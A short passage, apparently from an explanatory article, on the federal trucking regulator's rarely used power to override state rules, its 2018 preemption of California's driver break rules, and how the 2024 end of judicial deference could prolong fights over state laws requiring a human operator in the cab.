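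FMCSA has rarely used the power. Its best-known attempt was in 2018, when it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. The Teamsters and others challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court upheld it, partly by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024, so FMCSA would now have to convince judges that its reading was the best one. A dispute over a state's operator law could easily last several years, during which companies would have to put somebody in the cab or stay out of the state.
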